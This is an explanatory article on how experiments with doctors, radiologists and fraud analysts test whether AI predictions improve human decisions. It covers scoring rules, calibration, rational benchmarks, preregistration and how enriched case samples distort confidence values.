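# Experiments on AI-assisted decisions by real experts: how they are designed and what they can show

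## What these experiments are and what they compare

Experiments on AI-assisted decisions test whether people decide better when they can see a computer model's prediction. The experimenter gives each participant a series of cases, such as X-ray images or descriptions of patients, shows the model's prediction for some or all of them, and compares the resulting decisions with those people make unaided. Hospitals, banks, courts and child welfare agencies already show such predictions to staff who make the final decision, and a model that is accurate on its own does not necessarily make its users' decisions accurate. Some experiments use people who make such decisions for a living, mostly doctors, but many more use members of the public recruited online.

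### One trial

A study of British family doctors illustrates what participants do in these experiments. Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou (2022), in *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, asked 157 general practitioners (GPs) to judge twenty invented patients whose symptoms might point to bowel cancer. For each patient, the GP read a short description of the patient's background, risk factors and symptoms. The GP then estimated how many of 100 such patients would be likely to have the cancer, gave a range around that number, and said how likely they were to refer the patient for urgent investigation. Next, the GP saw the same description with an estimate from QCancer, a risk calculator built into the software that GPs use. The GP could revise the answers or keep them, but had to retype them either way, so that no one would keep an answer just to save effort.

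If a doctor first estimates 10, sees the algorithm's estimate of 30 and settles on 20, the doctor has moved half the distance, which researchers record as a "weight of advice" of 0.5. The average in this study was 0.54, but only 12% of final estimates were about halfway between the two estimates. In 29% of responses the doctor did not move at all, and in 27% the doctor adopted the algorithm's figure.

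Because the patients were invented, nobody could check whether they had cancer, so the study measured how much doctors changed their judgments. Studies that use real past cases can also score each decision against a reference standard, the answer the study counts as correct. Procedures also vary. In *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology*, 37 health professionals looked at photographs of skin conditions, typed a diagnosis, and rated their confidence on a four-point scale before seeing the model's three leading suggestions. In *The effect of CT texture-based analysis using machine learning approaches*, four radiologists had to distinguish an inflammation of the pancreas from a cancer in 50 patients. They rated every case from 0 to 100 without help, then again more than a month later with a bar graph of the model's probability for each disease.

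### The basic terms

The model in the pancreas study is a **classifier**, which assigns each case to one of a fixed set of classes, here inflammation or cancer. The percentage on the bar graph is a **confidence value**, a number the classifier attaches to its prediction. People usually read it as the probability that the prediction is correct.

Whether they should read it that way depends on **calibration**, the match between stated confidence and observed frequency. The classifier is well calibrated at 80% if about 80 in every 100 patients for whom its output is "cancer, 80%" have cancer. If only 60 do, it is overconfident, and a radiologist who takes the number at face value will follow the classifier too readily.

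Medical studies rarely report only the percentage of correct answers, because a reader can score well on that measure while missing every patient with the disease. Suppose 100 of 1,000 chest X-rays show tuberculosis. A reader who calls all 1,000 healthy is right 90% of the time. A reader who flags 80 of the 100 diseased cases and correctly clears 810 of the 900 healthy ones is right 89% of the time. Studies therefore usually also report **sensitivity**, the share of diseased cases the reader catches (80% for the second reader), and **specificity**, the share of healthy cases the reader correctly clears (90%).

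Both figures depend on how suspicious a film must look before the reader flags it. Someone who flags a film at the first hint of suspicion will catch more disease, and raise more false alarms, than someone who waits until nearly certain. The **AUROC** (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't depend on any single cut-off. The curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every possible cut-off, and the area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen diseased case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. If three sick patients get scores of 90, 70 and 40, and two healthy ones get 50 and 20, the sick patient has the higher score in five of the six sick-healthy pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

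AUROC can be calculated for human readers as well as for classifiers. In *Improving pediatric hip fracture detection using deep learning*, the less experienced readers' mean AUROC rose from 0.735 to 0.818 with AI assistance. This means that, given one fractured hip and one sound hip, they would rank the fractured one as more suspicious about 82 times in 100 with assistance, compared with about 74 without it.

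AUROC depends only on how a classifier ranks cases, so it doesn't measure calibration. A classifier can therefore have an excellent published AUROC and still show users percentages they should not trust. For example, halving every confidence value would leave the AUROC unchanged but make the percentages badly misleading.

### Three ways of deciding

The experiments compare up to three ways of deciding: the human alone, the AI alone, and the human with AI. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) distinguish two kinds of success. **Augmentation** means the human with AI does better than the human alone. **Synergy**, a stricter standard, means the human with AI does better than both the human alone and the AI alone. Their pooled analysis of 106 experiments found, on average, augmentation but no synergy.

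Their main illustration comes from an experiment with laypeople. For *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023), Cabrera, Perer and Hong recruited 225 workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online jobs. One task was to pick the species of a photographed bird from a list of ten. Another was to decide whether a hotel review was genuine or fake. Both tasks had the same interface, pool of workers and AI accuracy. The researchers made up the AI's "predictions" in advance, without a working AI, so that 22 of the 30 each participant saw were right. They told participants that the system was 90% accurate.

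| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Human with AI | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird images | 81% | 73% | 90% | Augmentation and synergy |
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | Augmentation only |

With the hotel reviews, the AI helped people a great deal, but the AI alone was more accurate than people using it. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to trust it. The hotel review participants were right 55% of the time on a two-way choice, barely better than chance, and had little basis for deciding whether to overrule a prediction.

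This is plausible, but a third task in the same experiment gives some reason for caution. People alone scored about 90% at classifying satellite images, far above the AI, so they should have gained from working with the AI if the hypothesis is right. They showed no measurable gain, perhaps because 90% leaves little room to improve.

The 90% and 69% in the table appear to come from participants who saw warnings as well as the AI's predictions. The warnings covered the types of case where the AI did badly and stated how badly it did. Retellings such as MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together* leave out the warnings. Participants who saw predictions without warnings did not do significantly better overall than people with no AI in either task. On two species of woodpecker that the AI tended to confuse, they did worse than people with no AI. So the synergy with birds seems to have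 depended on people knowing where the AI was weak.

Participants made little use even of the warnings on the hotel reviews. The AI was right on 19 of 20 ordinary reviews, but on only 2 of 5 very short ones and 1 of 5 with many exclamation marks. Each review had only two possible answers, so a participant who followed the AI on the ordinary reviews and reversed its answer on the other ten would have scored 26 out of 30, or 87%. That is roughly the rational benchmark, the score an ideal decision maker would get with the same information. Cabrera and colleagues think that participants did not know what to do with a warning when they could not judge the review themselves.

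### When full automation is not on offer

Even when the AI alone does better than the human with AI, often nobody is proposing to remove the human. Lai, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making*, note that full automation is often undesirable in fields such as criminal justice and healthcare for safety, ethical and legal reasons. Sometimes a regulator decides how the work is divided. When software that marks suspicious areas on medical images came into use, the US Food and Drug Administration required the radiologist to interpret the images before looking at the marks, as *The Current State of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging and Nuclear Medicine* explains. Half of the GPs in the cancer study read a similar condition on their screens, which said that the algorithm was there to support referral decisions and was "not intended to determine" them.

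In such settings the practical question is augmentation: the doctor will decide either way, so the study should test whether the doctor decides better with the tool. It is still useful to score the AI alone, because if it does much better than the human with AI, people are not using good advice. But that score covers only what the study measured, so a classifier that labels scans better than radiologists may still be unable to do the rest of their job.

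### Where the method comes from

Radiologists were comparing readers long before AI. Yerushalmy (1947), in *Statistical Problems in Assessing Methods of Medical Diagnosis*, the paper that introduced the terms sensitivity and specificity, compared four kinds of chest film for finding tuberculosis. Five experts independently read films of the same people, and read one set again after two to three months. Inconsistent reading turned out to be a bigger problem than the choice of film. From the same 1,256 films, one expert picked out 56 positive cases and another 100. One reader seemed to miss between 24% and 30% of positive cases on the alternative films, but the same reader had missed 22% on a first reading of the standard films, judged against a second reading of the same films, so the alternative films were not clearly to blame. Modern reader studies still have several experts read the same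 cases, often with a gap of weeks before a second reading. According to *Opportunities and challenges of computer aided diagnosis in new millennium*, systematic work on computer-aided diagnosis began at the University of Chicago in the early 1980s, and in 1990 a team there reported that a detection program helped clinicians find microcalcifications, tiny calcium deposits, on mammograms.

Comparing the assisted human with two baselines draws heavily on human-factors research, which studies how people work with machines, for example in aviation. According to *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, a human with an automated aid usually performs better than one of the two alone and worse than the other. The hotel-review result fits this pattern, and the bird result is an exception. The same field introduced the idea of automation bias, which means giving the machine's advice more weight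 than it deserves relative to one's own evidence. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring decisions, quotes a standard definition that covers two errors. A radiologist commits an error of omission by overlooking a tumour because the software did not mark it, and an error of commission by reporting a tumour because the software marked healthy tissue. Over-reliance is the broader term for following AI advice that is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting advice that is right.

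The GPs' two-step trial, in which people answer, see advice and answer again, comes from psychologists who study advice, who call it the judge-advisor system. The questions were often trivia, such as the year the Suez Canal opened (an example from *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*), and at first the advice came from other people. In *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022) pooled 129 datasets and found that people moved 37% of the way towards advice of unstated quality, and 48% when the description of the adviser suggested high quality. The GPs moved further, at 54%. But Pálfi and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which national security professionals moved only 15% to 30% of the way, so we can't conclude from the GPs' result that experts are generally more open to algorithms.

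### Why there are fewer studies of real experts

Comparisons like that one are hard to settle because few experiments use experts. Lai and colleagues surveyed more than 100 papers and found that many of the tasks called for expertise but that the participants were seldom experts. More recent surveys also found few experts. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) examined 22 studies, 20 of which used novices. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) covers 121 studies of systems that explain their outputs, and only 35 of them reported domain experts as participants. These surveys draw heavily on computing research, so they probably undercount medical reader studies, but other professions do lack experiments with experts. Predicting whether a defendant will reoffend is a popular task, largely because the data are easy to get, but Lai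 and colleagues point out that it is unclear whether results from online workers would hold for judges.

Money is an obvious part of the explanation. Cabrera and colleagues paid each worker $2 for 30 judgements, which is about seven cents per judgement and about $450 in total. Pálfi and colleagues paid each GP £60 for 20 judgements, which is £3 per judgement and more than £9,000 in total. They could recruit by email only because they already had a list of 400 GPs from earlier work. The pancreas study had only four radiologists.

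Running the same experiment on experts and laypeople would show how much expertise matters, but laypeople cannot do most expert tasks. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) reports one study in which dermatology doctors and trainees diagnosed skin disease, and another in which 104 laypeople, mostly university staff and students, worked on a simulated task. Any difference between the two groups' results could therefore come from the task or from the training.

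## Stating the decision and the claim to be tested

Before recruiting anyone, researchers have to settle what participants will decide, what they will know when they decide, and what will count as a good decision. If any of this is vague, participants guess, and the researchers can't tell a bad decision from a sensible answer to a different question. *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2025) takes a definition of a decision problem from statistical decision theory and uses it to check whether experiments support the conclusions drawn from them.

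### The parts of a decision problem

Suppose a radiologist has to decide whether to recommend follow-up for a possible lung disease. The **uncertain state** is whether the patient has the disease. The **signal** is whatever the radiologist sees that bears on it. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the signal be nothing but a classifier's confidence value, which is always 5%, 30% or 80%. The **joint distribution** of signals and states gives the frequency of each combination. For 1,000 patients it might look like this:

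| AI's value for disease | Patients | With the disease | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 700 | 35 | 665 |
| 30% | 200 | 60 | 140 |
| 80% | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| All | 1,000 | 175 | 825 |

Before seeing the AI's value, the radiologist should put the chance of disease at 17.5%, the **prior** probability. After seeing "30%", she should put it at 60 out of 200, or 30%, the **posterior** probability. This classifier is calibrated, so the posterior equals the number on the screen.

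The **set of actions** here is recommending follow-up and not recommending it. The **scoring rule** gives a score to every pairing of an action with a state. In this example, the score is a penalty of 4 for a miss, 1 for a false alarm, and 0 for a correct decision. The best action has the lowest expected penalty given the posterior. At 30%, the expected penalty is 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 for recommending follow-up and 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 for not recommending it, so the radiologist should recommend it. In general, she should recommend follow-up whenever the probability exceeds the false-alarm penalty divided by the sum of the two penalties, which is 1/5, or 20%.

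Recommending follow-up is right for all patients with a value of 30%, even though 70% of them will turn out not to need it. Hullman and colleagues make the same point with an umbrella, which can be the right response to a forecast even if the day stays dry. They therefore judge a decision by what the person could have known, not by its outcome.

If a miss counts as 4 and a false alarm as 1, a radiologist who follows the 20% rule for all 1,000 patients has a total loss of 300, from 35 missed cases and 160 false alarms. This is the rational benchmark. Without the AI's values, the best she could do is never recommend follow-up, for a loss of 700. A colleague who waits until disease is more likely than not recommends follow-up only at 80% and has a loss of 400, but is right about 88.5% of patients, compared with 80.5% for the radiologist. A study that told participants a miss was four times as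 bad as a false alarm, then reported the percentage of correct answers, would rank the colleague first despite the higher loss. Hullman and colleagues therefore want researchers to evaluate decisions with the same scoring rule they gave participants.

### Asking for probabilities

Researchers can learn more by asking for a probability as well as a decision. From a report of 30% they can work out the best action however they weigh the possible errors, whereas "recommend follow-up" shows only that the estimate was above that doctor's own threshold. But the doctor needs a reason to report her true belief. A **proper** scoring rule provides one, because nobody can expect a better score by reporting anything else.

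Squared error is a proper rule. Someone who believes an event has a 30% chance and reports 30% expects a penalty of 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21. Reporting 0% raises the expected penalty to 0.30, and reporting 50% raises it to 0.25. Absolute error is not proper. Under that rule, the same person expects a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 30% but only 0.30 for reporting 0%, so they can lower their expected penalty by overstating their certainty.

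*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 227 radiologists that used a proper scoring rule. Some of them could win $120, and their chance of winning fell as their squared error rose. The instructions explained that honest best estimates gave the best chance of winning, and the mathematics was available on request. But the main analysis measures the absolute distance between the reported probability and the reference standard, and on that measure a radiologist who exaggerates can look better than an equally well-informed one who doesn't. By this measure, the AI's predictions made almost no difference on average, because they helped when the AI was confident and did harm when it was uncertain. The overall pattern held when the team analysed follow-up decisions and when it recalibrated each radiologist's reports,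 so exaggeration probably doesn't explain the results.

### Three claims and what each requires

To show that an AI raises average performance, researchers need a score and a fair comparison between people with and without the AI, usually through random assignment. They don't need to know the best possible score. Hullman and colleagues accept that such a study can establish a causal effect even if participants weren't told how common the disease was or how they would be scored. It can't establish that the unassisted group decided badly, since they may have done as well as anyone could with the information they had. The result also depends on which score the researchers use. In the example above, an AI display that persuaded radiologists to wait for 50% would raise both their accuracy and their costs.

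Testing whether one display is better than another requires the same kind of comparison, with people randomly assigned to displays. The displays should carry the same information, because otherwise one may do better only because it contains more. The scoring must also make some answers better than others. Hullman and colleagues imagine a study in which people see election forecasts as a table, a still graphic or an animation, and say whether they would vote. Participants earn 25 cents whenever their candidate wins a simulated election. The imagined researchers find that the animation makes people most sensitive to how close the race is, and conclude that it improves voting decisions. The study can't show this, because voting is free and the simulation ignores participants' votes, so no answer is better than any other.

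The claim that people use the AI badly is harder to support, because it implies that they could have used it better. Researchers need a rational benchmark, and they need to have given participants enough information to reach it. Accuracy below 100% doesn't show that people used the AI badly, since even the ideal decision maker in the example is wrong about 195 patients in 1,000. Doing worse than the AI alone doesn't show it either if participants couldn't have known how good the AI was.

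In an imagined study, participants decide whether to book each of 20 flights. They lose 50 cents each time they book a flight that is delayed or turn down one that is on time. They learn that the AI is 80% accurate at predicting delays and see its "confidence" for each flight. The researchers don't tell them how common delays are, or whether "confidence" means the probability that that particular prediction is right. Participants who also see explanations follow more wrong advice, so the researchers conclude that explanations cause over-reliance. According to Hullman and colleagues, the study can't support that conclusion, because even a perfectly rational participant couldn't have worked out the best choice.

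The missing base rate can determine which decision is right. Take a classifier that catches 80% of diseased patients and correctly clears 80% of healthy ones. If half of all patients have the disease, 80% of those it flags are ill. If 5% have it, the classifier flags 40 ill patients and 190 healthy ones in every 1,000, so only 17% of those it flags are ill. If a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, a doctor should act on the flag in the first case and disregard it in the second. Someone who knows only that the AI is "80% accurate" can't tell which to do.

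If participants fall short despite having enough information, researchers can ask why. Hullman and colleagues distinguish four sources of loss. A radiologist may start from the wrong base rate, misread the display, revise her estimate by the wrong amount, or choose the wrong action for her final estimate. She may also have misunderstood the task, so researchers who test for any one of these errors are also assuming that she understood the instructions.

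Without a reference standard or a scoring rule, the study of British GPs can't show whether they should have followed the algorithm more closely.

### How often studies give participants enough information

To see how common the problem is, Hullman and colleagues examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions, published at computing conferences between 2018 and 2021 and taken from the survey by Lai and colleagues. Seven concerned only perceptions or matters of taste, such as reactions to music recommendations. The other 39 drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only 10 of the 39 (26%) gave participants enough information to identify the best decision, and 3 of those 10 did so only in some conditions. Another 25 did not, and the remaining 4 described their procedure in too little detail to tell. Only 7 of the 39 evaluated answers by the same rule they used to reward participants,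 and 14 paid everyone a flat fee.

Some studies gave participants sufficient but inaccurate information, most often by quoting the AI's accuracy on test data and then showing cases on which it was more or less accurate. In the experiment with birds and hotel reviews, for example, Cabrera and colleagues told participants that the AI was 90% accurate, but its accuracy on the cases shown was well below that.

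The 26% figure depends on judgement, and the people judging were advocates of the criterion. Two of them divided up the studies and discussed the hard cases. In an earlier blog post, *minimum criteria for studies evaluating human decision making* (2024), Hullman counted 6 of 35 in a sample of the same size, so some classifications evidently changed. By either count, most of the studies fail the criterion. How experiments with experts would fare is less clear, because the studies in Lai and colleagues' survey seldom used experts and the sample contains no medical journals.

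### Experts who already know the field

Hullman and colleagues give a reason to tell even a radiologist how common pneumonia is in the study's cases, although she knows far more about the disease than the experimenters do. Researchers who rely on her existing knowledge are also testing whether it fits their particular set of cases. If 5% of her own patients have a disease and 50% of the study's cases do, her knowledge will mislead her, and her errors will be partly due to the case mix. In the blog post, Hullman also argues that leaving the task vague does not make it more realistic, because people have different goals and beliefs in an experiment than at work.

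A benchmark can still account for what experts know if researchers treat each expert's unaided judgement as part of the signal. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) record each participant's answer before showing the AI's. They then calculate how well an ideal decision maker would do by choosing between the two answers case by case, and compare this with a baseline of always following the human or always following the AI, whichever does better.

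Suppose a doctor and an AI disagree on 30 cases, and the AI is right on 18 of them and the doctor on the other 12. Always following the AI gets 18 right. If the AI is right on 15 of the 18 clear images but only 3 of the 12 blurred ones, someone who follows the AI on clear images and the doctor on blurred ones gets 15 + 9 = 24 right. Those 6 additional correct answers are the most that choosing well between the two can add to always following the AI. If the possible gain were zero, no participant could achieve synergy by choosing between the two answers. Guo and colleagues also distinguish following the AI too often from following it on the wrong cases.

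Choosing between the expert's answer and the AI's rules out blending them, which matters when experts give probabilities. Agarwal and colleagues instead estimated statistically how well each radiologist's unaided probability and the AI's prediction could together predict the reference standard. The combination reached an AUROC of 0.88, against 0.85 for the AI alone, so the radiologists knew something that the AI's predictions left out, but it added only a little. This is worth checking in every study, because experts' private knowledge may add less than they think. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that statistical predictions usually match or beat those of human experts in direct comparisons.

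The radiologists could not have calculated this benchmark themselves. They saw figures on the AI's performance and 50 example X-rays with its predictions, and had to pass a comprehension test, but nobody told them how far their own errors overlapped with the AI's. They would need to know this to combine their own judgment with the AI's predictions correctly. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether the radiologists reasoned badly or reasoned well from mistaken beliefs about the AI. Their benchmark therefore shows how much value went unused, but not that the radiologists were irrational. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) examines how people revise their beliefs when, like these radiologists, they don't know the process that generates the AI's recommendations, and finds suggestive signs of some of the same behaviour in the radiologists' data.

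### Whether to tell experts what errors cost

Experts also have their own views about which errors are worse. Agarwal and colleagues did not tell the radiologists how bad each error was. They asked for both a probability and a follow-up decision, and used the two to infer how each radiologist weighed a false alarm against a miss. The median estimate was that a false alarm is about half as bad as a miss (0.49), which implies recommending follow-up when the probability is above 33%. A quarter of the estimates were below 0.27, which implies a threshold of about 21% or less, and another quarter were above 1.26, which implies a threshold of about 56% or more. At a probability of 30%, then, some radiologists would recommend follow-up and the typical one would not. A researcher who scored them all as if a miss were four times as bad as a false alarm would record the typical radiologist's decision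 as an error, even though she had only weighed the two errors differently.

The same numbers are also an argument for imposing a scoring rule. If radiologists' thresholds range from 21% to 56%, their decisions differ partly because of skill and partly because of values, and a single rule removes the differences in values. Letting participants decide for themselves how bad each kind of error is doesn't preserve the values they apply at work either. A participant who misses a tumour in a past case harms no patient and faces no lawsuit. She has to imagine how bad the error would be, and the researchers won't know what she imagined.

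The case against imposing a ratio is that weighing errors is part of an expert's job. A hospital that wants to know what will happen when it installs an AI needs to see its radiologists apply their own thresholds, and a study that imposes four to one may mostly measure how well they follow an unfamiliar instruction. One ratio also can't be right for every patient, since a needless biopsy is worse for someone frail. In some fields it is hard even to list the possible actions. A researcher who studies deteriorating hospital patients commented on Hullman's post that the response can range from hanging a bag of fluids to calling an emergency team. Patients who respond to treatment also never have the outcome the model predicted, so the correct answer is hard to establish.

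Bonuses probably won't resolve the issue, since the $120 bonus in the radiology experiment made no significant difference to accuracy. Hullman and colleagues would reply that a scoring rule is meant to define a good answer, whether or not it makes anyone try harder.

The choice should depend on the claim. If the claim is about an AI's effect on practice, it seems better to let experts weigh misses against false alarms themselves and to report the two errors separately, so that readers can apply their own weights. If the claim is that experts misjudge probabilities, a proper scoring rule is enough, and nobody has to agree on how bad a miss is. Only the claim that their final decisions are wrong requires a ratio for how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm, which the researchers must either state in advance or estimate for each expert. Estimates can be misleading, because a radiologist who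 routinely overstates probabilities will seem to mind false alarms more than she does.

Researchers should also ask for a decision that the experts make at work. Agarwal and colleagues asked radiologists whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up, but acknowledged in the instructions that the same doctor doesn't usually make both the diagnosis and that decision. The inferred costs are therefore a less certain guide to how radiologists behave at work.

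### What to settle in advance

Before collecting data, researchers can simulate an ideal decision maker on their planned cases, with and without the AI. Hullman and colleagues recommend this because in some designs the AI cannot improve decisions. For example, if a classifier's values were only ever 5% or 15%, and the threshold for acting was 20%, a rational user would never act, with or without the classifier, however good it was.

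They can then preregister the design by filing a dated public plan before the results are in. *Why I don't trust most human-AI interaction experimental research* (Collins, 2025) compares the field to experimental psychology before the mid-2010s, when flexible analysis gave researchers several chances at a positive result. Decision studies also allow plenty of flexibility. In the example with 1,000 patients, switching from costs to accuracy changes which radiologist looks better. A useful plan therefore fixes the claim, the actions, the reference standard, the scoring rule with any cost ratio, and the main comparison. If the claim is that people use the AI badly, the plan should also fix the formula for the rational benchmark and list what participants will know.

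Agarwal (2022), in *Human Experts and Artificial Intelligence*, registered the larger part of the radiology experiment two days before its start date. The plan specified 200 radiologists reading 60 cases each and 50 reading 100 each, of whom 159 and 35 took part. It named two main outcomes, error in the reported probability and incorrect follow-up recommendations, for each of three groups of diseases. The team could still have chosen which of these six results to emphasize, but the published paper reports probability errors for all three groups, and the AI's average effect on them was close to zero in each. The finding that the AI didn't help on average therefore comes from a test chosen in advance. As the paper acknowledges, the plan did not include the model of belief updating that the team uses to explain this finding, so the explanation came after the data and needs confirming in a new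 experiment.

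## Choosing the experts, the cases and the right answers

A registered plan can fix the claim and the scoring rule, but the result still depends on who takes part, which cases they see and how the researchers decide what was correct. Two experiments on credit card fraud used the same three analysts and the same retailer, but led to opposite conclusions about whether an AI score makes analysts more accurate.

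### The same fraud analysts, tested twice

The retailer's classifier scored each purchase from 0 to 1,000 for risk of fraud. The system automatically approved purchases below 500 (82% of the total), blocked those above 617 (3%) and sent most of the rest to human analysts. *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) tested whether the score helped analysts with purchases in this middle band. The sample was rebalanced so that half the purchases were fraudulent, and the analysts could only accept or decline. With the purchase details alone, they were right 62% of the time and took 60 seconds per purchase. When they also saw the score, they took 45 seconds but were right only 51% of the time.

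In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) brought the three analysts back and made the task more like their job. Fraud made up 15% of the purchases, its actual rate in the band, and analysts could escalate a doubtful purchase to a senior colleague. This time the score raised accuracy from 76.6% to 82.2%.

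Both accuracy figures are hard to interpret. In the first experiment, the analysts' hit and false-alarm rates imply that they declined only about a quarter of the purchases even though half were fraudulent, presumably because they expected fraud to be as rare as it is in their normal work. In the second, someone who approved every purchase would have been right 85% of the time, which is more often than the analysts were, with or without the score.

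Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore also measured lost revenue. They estimated that a missed fraud costs the retailer three times the value of the purchase, and that blocking a legitimate purchase costs 0.8 times its value, based on a 50% chance of losing the sale and a 10% chance of losing future business worth three times as much. A missed fraud therefore costs 3.75 times as much as a false alarm on a purchase of the same value. The analysts lost 9.5% of the possible revenue without the score and 8.9% with it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The score had mainly prevented false alarms, the cheaper error. If fraudulent and legitimate purchases were worth about the same on average, approving everything would have lost roughly 13%, so the analysts saved revenue in a way that the accuracy figures don't reflect.

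The score cut the average time per purchase from 79 to 51 seconds. But the team assumed that every escalation took ten minutes, and analysts escalated 2.2% of purchases with the score, down from 5.9% without it. About 22 of the 28 seconds saved depend on that assumption.

Both teams also tested explanations that listed the six details with the most influence on the score. In the first experiment, accuracy with explanations was 57% to 60%, an apparent partial recovery from 51%, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. In the second, explanations didn't improve on the score alone, and most of them slowed the analysts down. Explanations built from randomly chosen details did about as well as genuine ones.

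Amarasinghe and colleagues attribute the different conclusions to the difference in design. That is plausible, but they changed several things at once, so nobody can tell which change mattered. The original drop in accuracy may also have been partly chance, since its p-value was 0.08. In both experiments the analysts worked first without the score and then with it, so practice could explain some of the improvement in the second experiment. The team also set the cost figures after the experiment, partly by consulting the analysts, so it kept some of the flexibility that preregistration is meant to remove. Still, a result from a balanced sample scored by accuracy was a poor guide to the job, even with the same people at the same firm.

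### Who takes part

The three analysts were the partner organisation's entire staff for this work, so they were the right people to study to predict what would happen there. But they share an employer and its habits, and a sample of three shows little about how much analysts differ. They said in interviews that managers regularly tell them what to prioritise, and that the priorities change with the client and the season. Analysts at another firm might balance speed and caution differently.

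Researchers also have to define expertise for the task. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, had nine readers look for aneurysms, which are bulges in the brain's arteries. Board-certified radiologists with two or three years of brain imaging counted as only "moderately experienced". The "very experienced" readers were certified specialists in brain imaging, and the "inexperienced" ones were trainees who had done at most a year of brain imaging.

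These distinctions affected the results. With the AI, the trainees' sensitivity rose from 69% to 100%, while the other two groups were already at 94% or more and barely changed. A study that recruited only trainees, who are usually easier to find, would have reported a large benefit that the specialists didn't get. Experts can also be experienced at the task but new to the tool. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tested ten breast-screening readers with a median of 14 years' experience, but Hall (2026) notes in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* that they had little experience of using AI, so they may have been learning how far to trust it during the experiment.

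Volunteers are also a problem, because experts who agree to join an AI study may be unusually interested in AI or unusually confident. Researchers can seldom check this, since they have no results for the people who declined. In some studies, the researchers themselves read the cases. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) used three radiologists, two of whom also co-wrote the paper. Using colleagues saves money and ensures that the readers follow the protocol, but they may read cases differently if they know the hypothesis.

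Payment is easier to control. A flat fee rewards finishing quickly, so many researchers add a bonus for good answers. In an online experiment on house prices, Hemmer, Vössing and colleagues (2022) paid each participant £5 and gave the best 10% another £1 (*On the Effect of Information Asymmetry in Human-AI Teams*). This kind of prize is simple to explain, but it isn't a proper scoring rule, because a participant may have a better chance of winning with a bold guess than with an honest one.

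For professionals, the bigger difference is probably what is at stake at work. One fraud analyst found the experiment much less stressful than the job because there were fewer purchases to review in the time allowed. Some of the analysts also seem to have checked the explanations more carefully than they would in live work. Two of the aneurysm readers said that possible legal consequences would make them feel compelled to follow up anything the AI marked, even if they doubted it, and a bonus can't reproduce that pressure.

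### Enrichment and what it does to confidence values

The fraud teams took their cases from the band that analysts review. This is the right population for the question, but it leaves the AI little room to help because the system has already handled the cases with the most decisive scores. Most medical studies depart from the natural population in another way, by **enrichment**, which means including far more positive cases than experts would normally see. Enrichment reduces the number of cases each expert must read. If 3 in every 1,000 screening mammograms show cancer, a study that needs 50 cancers would otherwise require every reader to read about 16,700 mammograms.

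Enrichment changes the base rate, and with it what a flag from the AI means. Suppose a classifier has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. For 1,000 cases, the results would be:

| Share of cases with the disease | Diseased cases flagged | Healthy cases flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450 | 50 | 90% |
| 10% | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 1% | 9 | 99 | 8% |

A doctor who learns that an AI's flags are nearly always right in a study where half the patients have the disease will trust those flags far too much in a clinic where only 1% of patients have it.

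The same arithmetic applies to confidence values, and it is simplest in odds. This classifier flags 90% of diseased cases and 10% of healthy ones, so a flag multiplies the odds of disease by 9. In the study, where half the cases are positive, a flag raises the odds from 1:1 to 9:1, a probability of 90%. In the clinic, where 1% are positive, it raises them from 1:99 to 9:99, a probability of about 8%. The starting odds are 99 times higher in the study than in the clinic, so the odds for every confidence value should also be multiplied by 99. A scan that should get a value of 10% in the clinic (odds of 1:9) should get 92% in the study (odds of 11:1).

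A classifier calibrated for the clinic therefore gives probabilities of disease that are far too low in an enriched study, and one calibrated on the study's cases gives probabilities that are far too high in the clinic. Researchers can recalculate the probabilities for the study, but then participants see numbers that the real product would never show. They can also leave the probabilities unchanged and tell participants which population they refer to, but then participants have to do the conversion themselves. The conversion is valid only if the researchers drew the diseased cases at random from all diseased cases and the healthy cases at random from all healthy ones. If they picked difficult cases, there is no simple formula for it.

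### Enrichment also changes the experts

Al-Bazzaz and colleagues used 758 mammograms from a Swedish screening programme. Half the women had a cancer diagnosis within two years. Because the programme had kept the original readings, the researchers could compare this enriched study with ordinary practice.

| Who read the mammograms | Cancers caught | Healthy women cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Original screening radiologists | 61% | 98% |
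| Study radiologists without AI | 81% | 67% |
| Study radiologists with AI | 75% | 86% |

In the last two rows, radiologists missed a net 23 more cancers with AI than without it, but this comparison is misleading on its own because the radiologists without AI recalled more women than any screening programme could sustain. If 3 in 1,000 women had cancer, they would recall about 326 healthy women per 1,000, whereas the original radiologists would recall about 16. The researchers had set the AI's cut-off to match radiologists in ordinary screening, so the AI seems to have moved the readers part of the way back to normal screening practice.

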